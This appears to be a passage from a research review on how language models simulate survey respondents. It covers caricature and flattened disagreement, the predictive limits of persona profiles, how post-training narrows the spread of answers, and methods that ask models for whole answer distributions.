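A newer study, *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), found a similar pattern when it compared simulated answers with those from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were 1.5% and up to 67%. The study concludes that models exaggerate group differences instead of flattening them. But this share also rises when people within each group become too alike. In the invented example, if the simulated averages had stayed at the correct 45 and 55 and only the spread within groups had shrunk to 5, politics would still have explained 50% of the variance. So the study shows that simulated people's politics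 predicts their answers far too well, but these shares alone don't show that the two sides are further apart than in reality.

Models can nevertheless be right about which groups differ. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compared simulated answers to candidate questions with real responses. Ranked by average answer, the 22 questions came out in a similar order in both (a correlation of 0.71). For three of the four group divisions tested, the simulation also predicted which questions the groups would answer differently and in which direction. But the simulated respondents agreed with each other more than real people did. After the researchers trained the model on an earlier round of the survey, it correctly ranked the questions by how much people's answers varied, but still underestimated the variation.

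The same faults appear in experiments. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites six comparisons in which model answers varied less than human ones, and large replications in which experimental treatments had bigger effects on models than on people. A company that tests two messages on simulated customers may therefore see a larger, less noisy difference than it would with real customers.

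A simulation can also produce the right amount of disagreement while giving groups the wrong positions. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, divide the divergence between simulated groups by the divergence between the corresponding real ones, so that less than 100% means flattening and more than 100% means caricature. Their groups were countries, and the same models flattened or caricatured the differences depending on how the researchers wrote the profiles. They point out that two groups could swap positions without changing the measure. A simulation in which Democrats and Republicans gave each other's answers would therefore score 100%.

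### Do some topics produce more caricature?

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) found in *CoMPosT*, an early study of caricature in simulated people, that caricature was worst on general, uncontroversial topics. They had GPT-4 write online forum comments as 15 kinds of people, such as "a conservative" or "a person". The topics came in pairs, one general and one specific, such as abortion and whether abortion should be legal. Half of the pairs came from a how-to website and half from a site that lists public controversies.

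Cheng and colleagues first checked whether a classifier could tell a persona's comments from those of the unspecified "person". Then they measured how far the comments leaned towards the persona's typical language and away from the topic's:

exaggeration = (s − s_topic) / (s_persona − s_topic)

Here s measures how closely the comments resemble the persona's typical language, s_topic is the same measure for "a person" writing about the topic, and s_persona is the same measure for the persona writing with no topic. A score near 0 means the comments read like anybody's remarks on the subject, and a score near 1 means they read like the persona talking about itself. For example, when the topic was computers and electronics, the simulated nonbinary person wrote mostly about identity.

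The five highest-scoring topics were health, philosophy and religion, education and communications, relationships, and finance and business. Controversial topics scored lower, and specific ones lower still. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend specific topics for simulating people.

Later work doesn't clearly support *CoMPosT*'s finding about controversy. *When Synthetic Users Fail* found dramatic exaggeration on political and identity-linked questions. But the two studies measure different things. *CoMPosT* measured what a persona writes about, compared with GPT-4's own defaults, and a broad topic like health leaves a persona room to bring up its identity. *When Synthetic Users Fail* measured which answer a persona picks, compared with real people's answers. A simulated conservative could write an on-topic comment about abortion and still take a position that is too stereotypical.

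The figures on banks give the older finding some support. Real people's politics explain almost none of their confidence in banks, so nearly any link a model draws between the two is an exaggeration. Real partisans differ a lot on abortion, so a model can draw a strong link between politics and views on abortion without going far wrong. It may therefore be safer to simulate partisans on subjects that already divide them than on subjects that don't, but checking this would require comparing simulated answers with real ones on both kinds of subject.

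A low caricature score in *CoMPosT* doesn't rule out stereotypes. Comments by simulated women scored low, but when GPT-4 had no topic, one simulated woman praised her new vacuum cleaner.

### Do opposed views survive a conversation?

A survey records disagreement between people who don't talk to each other. If simulated people give up their positions as soon as they start talking, developers can't use them to study arguments, focus groups or negotiations.

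Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, tested this with nine statements, from "Taxes help to meet the needs of society" to "Coca-Cola is better than Pepsi". They gave each simulated person an age, gender, region, neighbourhood type and education level. Some also got a hint about their view, such as "You drink Pepsi", or a firm stance, such as liking Pepsi and hating Coca-Cola. Each simulated person rated the statement from 1 to 5 and answered nine yes-or-no questions about how easily others sway them. The researchers then paired the simulated people in all combinations of views, let each speak up to five times, and used another model, Qwen3-32B, to score how much the two agreed, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely).

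Pairs with opposed views mostly still disagreed at the end. When Gemma-3-12B played the people, pairs who had given the same rating ended with an average agreement of 3.76, while pairs who had given ratings of 1 and 5 ended at 1.90. This pattern was statistically significant in five of the nine models.

The simulated people were less lifelike in the details. Telling two of them with opposite views to take a firm stance should make them agree less, but it raised their agreement by 0.20 points. Among pairs with opposite views, those least open to persuasion agreed the most. Pairs who both disliked something agreed less (2.6) than pairs who both liked something (4.8). On each of the more detailed tests, at most one of the nine models behaved as theories of human behaviour predict. Mooney and colleagues conclude that simulated people can look human on the surface without acting consistently with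 their own stated views.

Some of these anomalies may come from the measurements. In one published example, two simulated women both say that immigration harms the country, but the judge gives the conversation scores of 2, 1, 1 and 1, as if they completely disagreed. The judge seems to have scored their agreement with the opening statement instead of with each other. That would lower the scores of pairs with a shared dislike and could explain much of the gap between 2.6 and 4.8. It would matter less for opposed pairs, who disagree with each other anyway.

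The openness score has a similar problem. It counts every yes as a sign of openness, but one of the nine questions asks whether the person stands firm on well-researched decisions, and another asks whether the person is comfortable disagreeing with friends. A stubborn person would say yes to both and score as slightly more open. This makes it hard to interpret the finding that the least open pairs agree most.

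The study also has no human conversations to compare with. Real people who disagree about taxes often soften their views out of politeness, so we don't know whether an average of 1.90 is too much disagreement or too little. All nine models were small, with at most 12 billion parameters. Many of the opposed pairs had their positions written into the prompt, so much of the disagreement came from the prompt itself.

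### When a model writes the profiles

In the examples so far, disagreement disappeared or was distorted when the simulated people answered questions. It can also disappear earlier, when a model writes their profiles, as in the simulated 2024 election in which every state went Democratic.

Li and colleagues generated about a million profiles with six open models. The drift to the left also appeared when they simulated the elections of 2016 and 2020, although the models had presumably seen those results in training. To check whether the bias came from one model, they gave the profiles written by each model to all the others, and found the same bias throughout. One further model, Yi-34B, leaned strongly to the right, so the direction of the drift depends on the model. A map on which every state is Democratic shows that the balance between the two sides was wrong almost everywhere, but not that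 disagreement has disappeared, because each state could have split 52 to 48.

The simulated people's tastes also shifted as models wrote more of the profiles. More of them chose an expensive environmentally friendly car over a cheaper one, preferred *La La Land* to *Transformers*, and thought a humanities degree more valuable than one in science or engineering. Li and colleagues have no answers from real people to these questions, so we can't tell whether the shift made the simulated answers less accurate. On the Pew survey questions, where they have real answers, the accuracy of the simulated opinions depended on the kind of profile, more so on some topics than on others.

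The language of the profiles may explain why the answers moved. Li and colleagues found that the free-form life stories were the most emotional and the most positive. Words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community" were common, while words about hardship or failure were rare. A sample with few bitter, isolated or struggling people is missing many of the people who would disagree with the rest, and instructing the model to answer faithfully can't add them.

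The simplest profiles had an advantage here because no model had written any part of them, and the Census Bureau publishes how their four facts (age, sex, race and state) combine across the population. For most other attributes, census data gives only separate totals. A researcher who draws each attribute separately from those totals can end up with someone who earns $500,000 a year and can't afford health insurance. The profile then has the same fault as the invented table of opinions, before the simulated person has answered anything.

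## Why do some questions move and others stay at the model's default?

There is some evidence for four causes. The profile may say little about how a person would answer. People may hardly disagree on the question, so even an accurate profile would change little. The model may treat the question as having one sensible answer, whoever the profile describes. Post-training may also have narrowed the range of answers the model gives to most questions. The evidence is strongest for thin profiles, which limit how accurate a simulation can be, and for post-training, which removes much of the variation in answers. The third explanation is closest to the common claim, but it rests mainly on one small study, in which answers to questions of taste also lost their variety.

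### What a profile says about the answer

A profile can improve a model's guesses about people only if people with different profiles tend to answer differently. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, checked this in ten datasets in which people had rated texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony. They fitted a regression to the human ratings, with no language model involved:

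rating = baseline + effect of the rater's profile + offset for the text + remainder

The profile includes facts such as age and gender and, in some datasets, attitudes and habits. The offset accounts for some texts seeming ruder than others to everyone. The regression then gives the share of the variance in the ratings that each part explains. For comparison, Hu and Collier ran a regression on how people voted in the 2012 US presidential election, where everyone answers the same question, so there is no offset.

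| What people rated or reported | Variance explained by the profile | Explained by the profile and the text |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness of emails | 1.4% | 45.4% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 2.9% | 31.9% |
| Irony in social media posts | 9.1% | 28.9% |
| Toxicity of social media posts (largest dataset) | 10.6% | 34.9% |
| Presidential vote | 71.9% | not applicable |

Hu and Collier report that profiles explain 1.4% to 10.6% of the variance in the labelling tasks, although the figure is 0.5% for one dataset in their table, from volunteers who gave few details about themselves. A profile that explains 3% of the variance is almost useless for telling two raters apart. Its predictions would correlate with the real ratings at about 0.17 (the square root of 0.03), compared with 0.85 for the vote. The difference is partly because American voting has become very predictable, and partly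 because the profiles in the election survey included attitudes and behaviour, so they came closer to stating the vote itself.

The regression also predicted how well persona prompts would work. Hu and Collier took 600 respondents and 21 questions from the election survey, and had models answer each question from two sets of facts about the person. The models predicted answers better when the facts explained more of the variance in real people's answers. One of the best models, a 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 2, captured 81% of the variance that the regression could explain. Where the regression explained less than 10% of the variance, the models' predictions often explained none. A researcher who has a few hundred real answers can therefore run the regression first to see whether a simulation is worth attempting.

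This regression describes people, so it predicts how accurately a persona prompt will reproduce their answers, not how much it will change the model's answers. Models often overreact to uninformative profiles. On one toxicity dataset, adding the rater's profile to the prompt raised the share of variance in human ratings that Llama-2-70B's ratings explained from 17% to 40%, although the profiles alone explained only about 3%. Most of that gain can't have come from knowing the rater, so the longer prompt probably corrected a general fault in how the model rated texts. GPT-4, which didn't have that fault, did slightly worse with profiles on the same data. Uninformative profiles can explain why simulated answers stay inaccurate, but they don't explain why some answers don't change.

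### Questions on which people agree

Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, predicted that simulations with profiles would match real answers better on divided questions than on near-unanimous ones, and that simulations without profiles would show the reverse. A model's default tends towards the majority view, so on a near-unanimous question extra detail can only pull it away from that view. On a divided question, the model needs to know how people differ.

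They call the spread of real answers human response variation and measure it in two ways. For options with no natural order, such as political parties, they use normalised entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ n

where pᵢ is the share of people who choose option i and n is the number of options. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when people split evenly across all the options. For ordered options, such as a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", they use a measure called dissention:

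D = −Σ pᵢ log₂(1 − |xᵢ − μ| / d)

where xᵢ is the position of option i on the scale, μ is the average answer and d is the distance between the two ends. Suppose half of the respondents choose 1 on a five-point scale and half choose 5. Dissention is then 1, its maximum. If half choose 2 and half choose 3, it is only 0.19. Entropy is 0.43 in both cases because it ignores how far apart the answers are.

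Fröhling and colleagues used the General Social Survey, its German counterpart, and the American and German parts of the World Values Survey. From each survey they took the ten questions with the least variation and the ten with the most, half of them with ordered answer options and half without. Six open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters answered as each respondent, using a profile containing five of that person's other survey answers. The researchers then compared the simulated totals with the real ones.

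The results mostly support the hypothesis. On average across models and surveys, adding profiles brought simulations closer to the real totals on divided questions but further from them on near-unanimous ones. The only exceptions were in the German General Social Survey, where the Llama models did better without profiles on divided questions and, under three of the six methods of choosing the five facts, the Qwen models did better with profiles on near-unanimous ones.

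However, a simulation could produce this pattern without any information about individuals. Fröhling and colleagues measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two sets of totals, which is 0 for identical totals and 1 for totals with no overlap. The table gives this distance for two invented simulations of a yes-or-no question.

| Simulated answers | Real people split 95 to 5 | Real people split 50 to 50 |
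|---|---|---|
| Everyone says yes | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| 60 say yes, 40 say no | 0.37 | 0.09 |

Without a profile, a model mostly gives the same answer, as in the top row. Profiles that make its answers vary produce results like those in the bottom row. The reversal appears even if the 40 people who say no are chosen at random. The finding is useful to anyone who needs only totals, but it doesn't show that the profiles matched the right answers to the right people.

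The way the facts were chosen affected the results, which is some evidence that their content mattered. Picking the five survey answers that correlated most with the target question worked best, ahead of asking the model which five would be most useful. The advantage was larger on divided questions. The models also chose inconsistently. The two smallest picked the fact they chose most often in only about 15% of reruns. But Fröhling and colleagues did not test randomly chosen facts, which would have shown how much a profile helps regardless of its content.

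Answers can also vary widely on questions that aren't about values. One of the questions with the most variation in Germany was whether the respondent's main job includes supervising other people. But almost all Germans give the same answer on whether terrorism is justifiable, which is a moral question.

### Disagreement between groups and within them

People can disagree on a question even when groups of people answer alike on average. Suppose 60% of a country says yes. If 60% of the young and 60% of the old say yes, knowing a person's age doesn't help predict their answer. If the two groups are the same size and 90% of one and 30% of the other say yes, age helps a lot. The overall share of yes answers and the entropy are the same in both cases.

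Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, measured disagreement between groups in Singapore's part of the World Values Survey. They divided 2,012 respondents by sex, age, ethnicity, religion and pairs of these, and found each group's most common answer to 214 questions. Their diversity score is 0 when all groups have the same most common answer, and rises towards 1 as these answers spread out.

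On 49 of the 214 questions, every group had the same most common answer. These included whether the respondent had been a victim of crime in the past year and whether immigration gives people from poor countries a better life. High-conflict questions included whether taxing the rich to help the poor is essential to democracy and how worried people are about a war involving Singapore. Questions about religion were the most divisive, with an average score of 0.318, and the groups did not all share the same most common answer on any of the 12. Questions about social trust and membership of organisations scored 0.084.

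Questions about ethical values scored only 0.109, lower than those about science, security or corruption. So a subject can sound contested and still produce the same most common answer in nearly every group. The ranking depends on the measure, though. When Tan and colleagues compared the groups' full spreads of answers instead, religion stayed first but the order of the other categories changed almost completely.

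GPT-4.1, told to answer as a typical Singaporean from a given group, chose that group's most common answer 57.4% of the time. That average includes both conflict and no-conflict questions. A model could answer every no-conflict question correctly while ignoring the profile, so its accuracy on them is weak evidence of how well it uses the profile.

Earlier labelling studies seem to point the opposite way from the survey results. Fröhling and colleagues cite Brown et al. (2025) and Sarumi et al. (2024), in which models reproduced people's labels better when the labellers agreed. Hu and Collier's results fall in between. They sorted texts by how often raters disagreed and by how far apart the ratings were. Profiles helped most where disagreement was frequent but narrow, as in ratings of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. They helped less on ratings of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, probably because a profile can move a model's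 rating from 3 to 4 but seldom from 0 to 4.

The studies may conflict partly because they measure different things. Hu and Collier compared predictions with each person's rating, while Fröhling and colleagues compared totals. Individual ratings are easier to predict when people agree, but profiles can more easily improve a predicted total when people disagree.

### Questions with one sensible answer

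A model can strongly favor one answer to a question that divides real people. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (Özkan, 2026) comes closest to testing whether this makes simulated people agree with each other, though it is a single-author preprint with small samples. Özkan built profiles from 2,414 Turkish respondents to the World Values Survey. For each scenario, he had simulated people choose one option each, and separately asked the same model how the whole population would split.

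In four scenarios, the most popular option got 36% in the split the model stated and 69% of the simulated people's choices. Özkan counts a run as collapsed if the second share exceeds the first by more than 15 percentage points, which happened in 17 of the 20 runs. He stresses that this compares two uses of a model and doesn't measure how real people choose. His later tests show that stated splits tend to be more spread out than real ones, so some of what he counts as collapse may be agreement that real people share.

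To find out which questions collapse, Özkan sorted 16 scenarios into three classes: those with one correct or sensible answer, those with a trade-off that depends on a person's values or budget, and those that are matters of taste or identity. He ran each scenario three times with 25 simulated people. The share choosing the most popular option was higher in scenarios with a single sensible answer, with a correlation of 0.55. Groups of simulated people also differed less in these scenarios, with a gap between groups of 0.11, compared with 0.37 for trade-offs. The gap was calculated in the same way as Wright and colleagues' gap between questionnaire and free-text answers. With two options, a gap of 0.37 would mean that, if 60% of one group chose the cheaper one, 23% of another did, while a gap of 0.11 would mean 60% and 49%.

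These figures only loosely support the common claim. A correlation of 0.55 means the class accounts for about 30% of the variation in how concentrated the answers are. The three runs of each scenario are not independent, so the effective sample size is closer to 16 than to 48. With 16 scenarios, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

Questions of taste fit the claim less well. They collapsed in 92% of runs, and 96% of the simulated people chose the same option in a question about food preferences. A single right answer can't explain this, because these questions have no wrong answers. Özkan concludes that models have a general tendency to give their most usual answer, and that it is strongest where that answer is also the sensible one. This also fits the design tests by Kuric and colleagues, in which simulated people with individual profiles mostly picked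 the same version.

A customer profile can weaken a model's default without removing it. In one test, GLM-5.2 booked a flight from Istanbul to Berlin for 60 simulated customers and chose the cheapest ticket 80% of the time. It paid more for comfort for 7% of the 27 middle-income customers and 32% of the 31 high-income customers. (The other two had low incomes.) The profile moved the choice in a sensible direction, but most high-income customers still got the cheapest ticket. It is unknown how many real high-income customers would choose the same.

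An answer can also stay the same because of how the task is designed. Özkan first tested whether simulated customers would buy a meal more often on a long flight than on a short one, and two of three models seemed to ignore flight length. But the long flight cost ten times as much and used up nearly the whole budget, so thrifty customers sensibly skipped the meal. When he held affordability constant, the share buying a meal rose with flight length by 35 percentage points for Qwen, 42 for Gemma and 10 for GLM.

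Özkan's placebo test gives reason for caution when answers do appear to move. An irrelevant change to the prompt moved the model's stated average opinion by 1.49 points on a ten-point scale, more than the 1.13 points from a relevant change. On its own, the 1.13-point shift would have looked like evidence that the model had reasoned about the change. The test asked the model for a whole population's answers instead of simulating individuals, but the placebo measures a noise floor just as an irrelevant profile does.

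### What post-training does to the spread

Models spread their answers much more widely before they are trained as assistants. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, which has only learned to continue text, with the Tulu 3 models that the research institute AI2 made from it, one for each stage of post-training. Ziaei gave every version the same 10,000 pairs of respondent and question from the World Values Survey, covering six questions and twelve countries. Each respondent's profile was about 60 words long and included traditional or secular values, trust in others and religion.

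She measured spread as a ratio:

spread ratio = standard deviation of simulated answers / standard deviation of real answers

A ratio of 1 is correct, and 0 means every simulated person gives the same answer. The Western countries in the table are Australia, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. The others are Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

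| Version of the model | Exact matches | Spread ratio | Western countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After learning from example replies | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After training on preferences | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Preference-trained version, trained further on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

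Half of the spread disappeared when the model learned to imitate example replies, before any training on human preferences, and accuracy hardly changed. Preference training, which people often blame for making models uniform, restored a little of the spread in this family. Training on real survey answers then improved accuracy but reduced the spread further, most of all outside the West. In Nigeria, the final version kept 11% of the spread.

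The base model's answers varied more than real people's, and its average error was larger than that of any Tulu version. It also received a plainer prompt, because it can't follow a chat format, so part of the drop in spread could come from the format. Still, its totals came closest to the real ones of all the models Ziaei tested. Results from SimBench, a benchmark of simulated human behaviour that Fröhling and colleagues cite, are consistent with this. Base models did better where people's answers varied a lot, and tuned models did better where people mostly agreed.

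Post-training can't be the whole cause of the lost spread, because even the best possible guesses from a profile would lose most of it. A guesser that gives the expected answer for each profile has a spread ratio equal to the square root of the share of variance that the profile explains. Ziaei estimated this ratio from real survey data by grouping people with matching profiles, and it averaged 0.31. That corresponds to profiles that explain about a tenth of the variance, which is near the top of the range that Hu and Collier found for labelling tasks.

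The final model's spread was above this limit in the Western countries, typically by a factor of about two, and below it in Ethiopia, Kenya and Nigeria. Its answers missed differences that the profiles support in those three countries, and seem to have exaggerated differences in the Western ones. This exaggeration can easily happen when a model always gives the most likely answer. If 55% of one group and 45% of another say yes, such a model will answer yes for everyone in the first group and no for everyone in the second.

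Asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, the final model answered "never" for all 1,544 simulated respondents, and GPT-4o's answers were just as uniform. Real answers vary, and the Kenyan average was 3.44 on a scale where 1 means "never". The models' answers about the importance of family were also nearly uniform, but they matched about nine in ten real people. A fixed default therefore causes trouble only where people differ from it. Not all models answered so uniformly. A small Qwen model's answers to the question about beating varied more than people's did, though they matched only 18.5% of real respondents.

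Tan and colleagues found that some models refused to answer such questions, at rates of up to 6.7%. The refusals were mostly on subjects such as homosexuality, domestic violence and abortion, and the researchers attributed them to safety training. When they briefly trained the models on each group's most common answers, the refusals largely disappeared and accuracy on new combinations of attributes rose by 17.4 percentage points on average. Further training could therefore change the defaults, although a model trained this way learns nothing about the members of a group who disagree with its most common answer.

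Post-training may also work against personas by giving the model a role of its own. Simulated users tend to be helpful, patient and focused on the task, which researchers call "assistant bias". Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for this bias in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They had the model reflect on each of 720 real conversations twice, once as the user and once as the assistant. They then subtracted the average activations for the assistant from those for the user to get a direction they call the user role vector. Adding this vector while the model writes pushes it towards the user's role.

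The vector changed the model's style. A judge rated the model's messages from 1 to 5 for brevity, informality and how gradually they gave information. With no instruction to act as a user, the average was 1.51, and the vector raised it to 3.76. The vector also pointed away from most of the assistant-like traits tested, especially being accommodating, rational and cooperative. This supports the view that an assistant's character competes with the persona in the prompt. But the vector came from a model that had already had post-training, so this result can't show that post-training created the vector's direction.

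Pushing the model harder with the vector did not make it better at simulating particular people. It predicted that the user would give up in 67% of real conversations that users had abandoned, up from 48%, but still identified the right moment only 4.4% of the time. In simulated maths tutoring, the vector made messages read more like real students' writing, but exaggerated the behaviour in the profiles by an average of 17.9 percentage points. Jeong and colleagues warn that it can also override the individual profile. A model can thus become more like users in general while matching the described user less closely.

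### What this implies for longer profiles

If thin profiles are the problem, adding facts should help only when those facts bear on the question. One example is the five survey answers that Fröhling and colleagues chose by correlation. They also cite a 2023 study by Hwang and others in which three past opinions on similar subjects worked as well as a profile with demographics, ideology and 16 random past opinions. In Özkan's tests, profiles built from five of a person's values predicted ten other attitudes 3 to 4 points better, on a 100-point scale, than demographics alone.

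Very detailed profiles have produced mixed results. Ziaei, and Fröhling and colleagues, both cite work by Park and others, who built simulated people from two-hour interviews. The simulations matched participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. Peng and colleagues built digital twins from hours of survey answers, but the twins' answers correlated only weakly with those of the real people. The results probably differ partly because the first counts matching answers and the second is a correlation.

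On questions where people agree, a longer profile doesn't help and can hurt. Fröhling and colleagues cite a finding from *Principled Personas* that irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, lowered accuracy on tasks with right answers by up to 30 points. Where the model has a strong default, a longer profile helps little unless the added facts bear on the choice. Özkan's model-written backstories lowered fidelity on survey questions by 10 to 11 points and cut the spread of answers to between 20% and 37% of the real spread. He suggests that telling a model to play a character shifts it into role-play. Ziaei's profiles already contained the values that the survey was designed to measure, and the answers still collapsed, so she doubts that missing information is the only cause.

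### Asking for the whole distribution at once

Instead of simulating individuals, one can ask the model directly what share of a population would choose each option, which Özkan calls the distribution-first approach. In three model families, this brought the simulated totals 7 to 10 points closer to the real Turkish ones on a 100-point scale. However, it overcorrected the spread ratios, which rose from 0.40–0.56 to 1.26–1.37, so the simulated population now disagreed more than the real one.

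Ziaei found the same overshoot with GPT-4o, which answered 2,130 World Values Survey questions in three ways, shown in the first three columns of the table. First, it answered as the person described. Second, it was prompted to answer as one randomly drawn real person who fitted the profile, and to avoid the most typical or acceptable answer. Third, it gave the probability of each answer for someone with that profile, and a program drew an answer at random from those probabilities.

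| | Answer as the person | Answer as a random match | State the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matches | 51.2% | 45.2% | 39.5% |
| Spread ratio, all questions | 0.61 | 0.68 | 1.34 |
| Spread ratio, "Can a man be justified in beating his wife?" | 0.00 | 0.37 | 1.02 |
| Spread ratio, "How important is family?" | 0.00 | 0.10 | 2.02 |

On the question about beating, the model had given the same answer for everyone, but when asked for probabilities, the ones it gave had a spread close to the real one. So in this case post-training seems to have changed which answer the model gives without removing what it had learned about how people differ. Raising the temperature did not restore the spread in a similar way. In Ziaei's survey-trained model, raising it from 0 to 1 changed 3.7% of the answers and moved the spread ratio from 0.50 to 0.51.

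Exact matches fall mostly because always giving the most common answer matches more individuals than varying the answers as people do. A researcher who needs to predict individuals should therefore use the likeliest answer, and one who needs the spread of opinion should use the probabilities. Nearly everyone says that family is very important, but the model's stated probabilities included disagreement that doesn't exist. Asking for a distribution therefore works worst on questions where the default was already right, and a researcher who knows from an earlier survey that people agree would do better to keep the default. Özkan also tried a mathematical correction that narrows the distribution without changing its average. It reduced the spread ratio to 1.11 and improved fidelity by 2.1 points.

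A model may also get totals right because it memorized them. Özkan tested both methods against the result of a past Turkish election. The stated distribution was closer to the official result than the survey respondents' own reports were, but that result was probably in the model's training data. The simulated individuals gave the largest party 88.0% of the vote, when it won 42.6%. For subgroups, whose answers are less widely published, the stated distributions were no more accurate than applying the national figures to each one.

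Özkan proposes combining the two methods. The model states the distribution once, and a program then assigns an answer to each simulated person so that the totals match the distribution and each answer suits the person's profile. This corrects the totals and takes one request to the model instead of thousands. But if the profile explains only 3% of the variance among real people, the program's choice of who gets which answer will be close to random.
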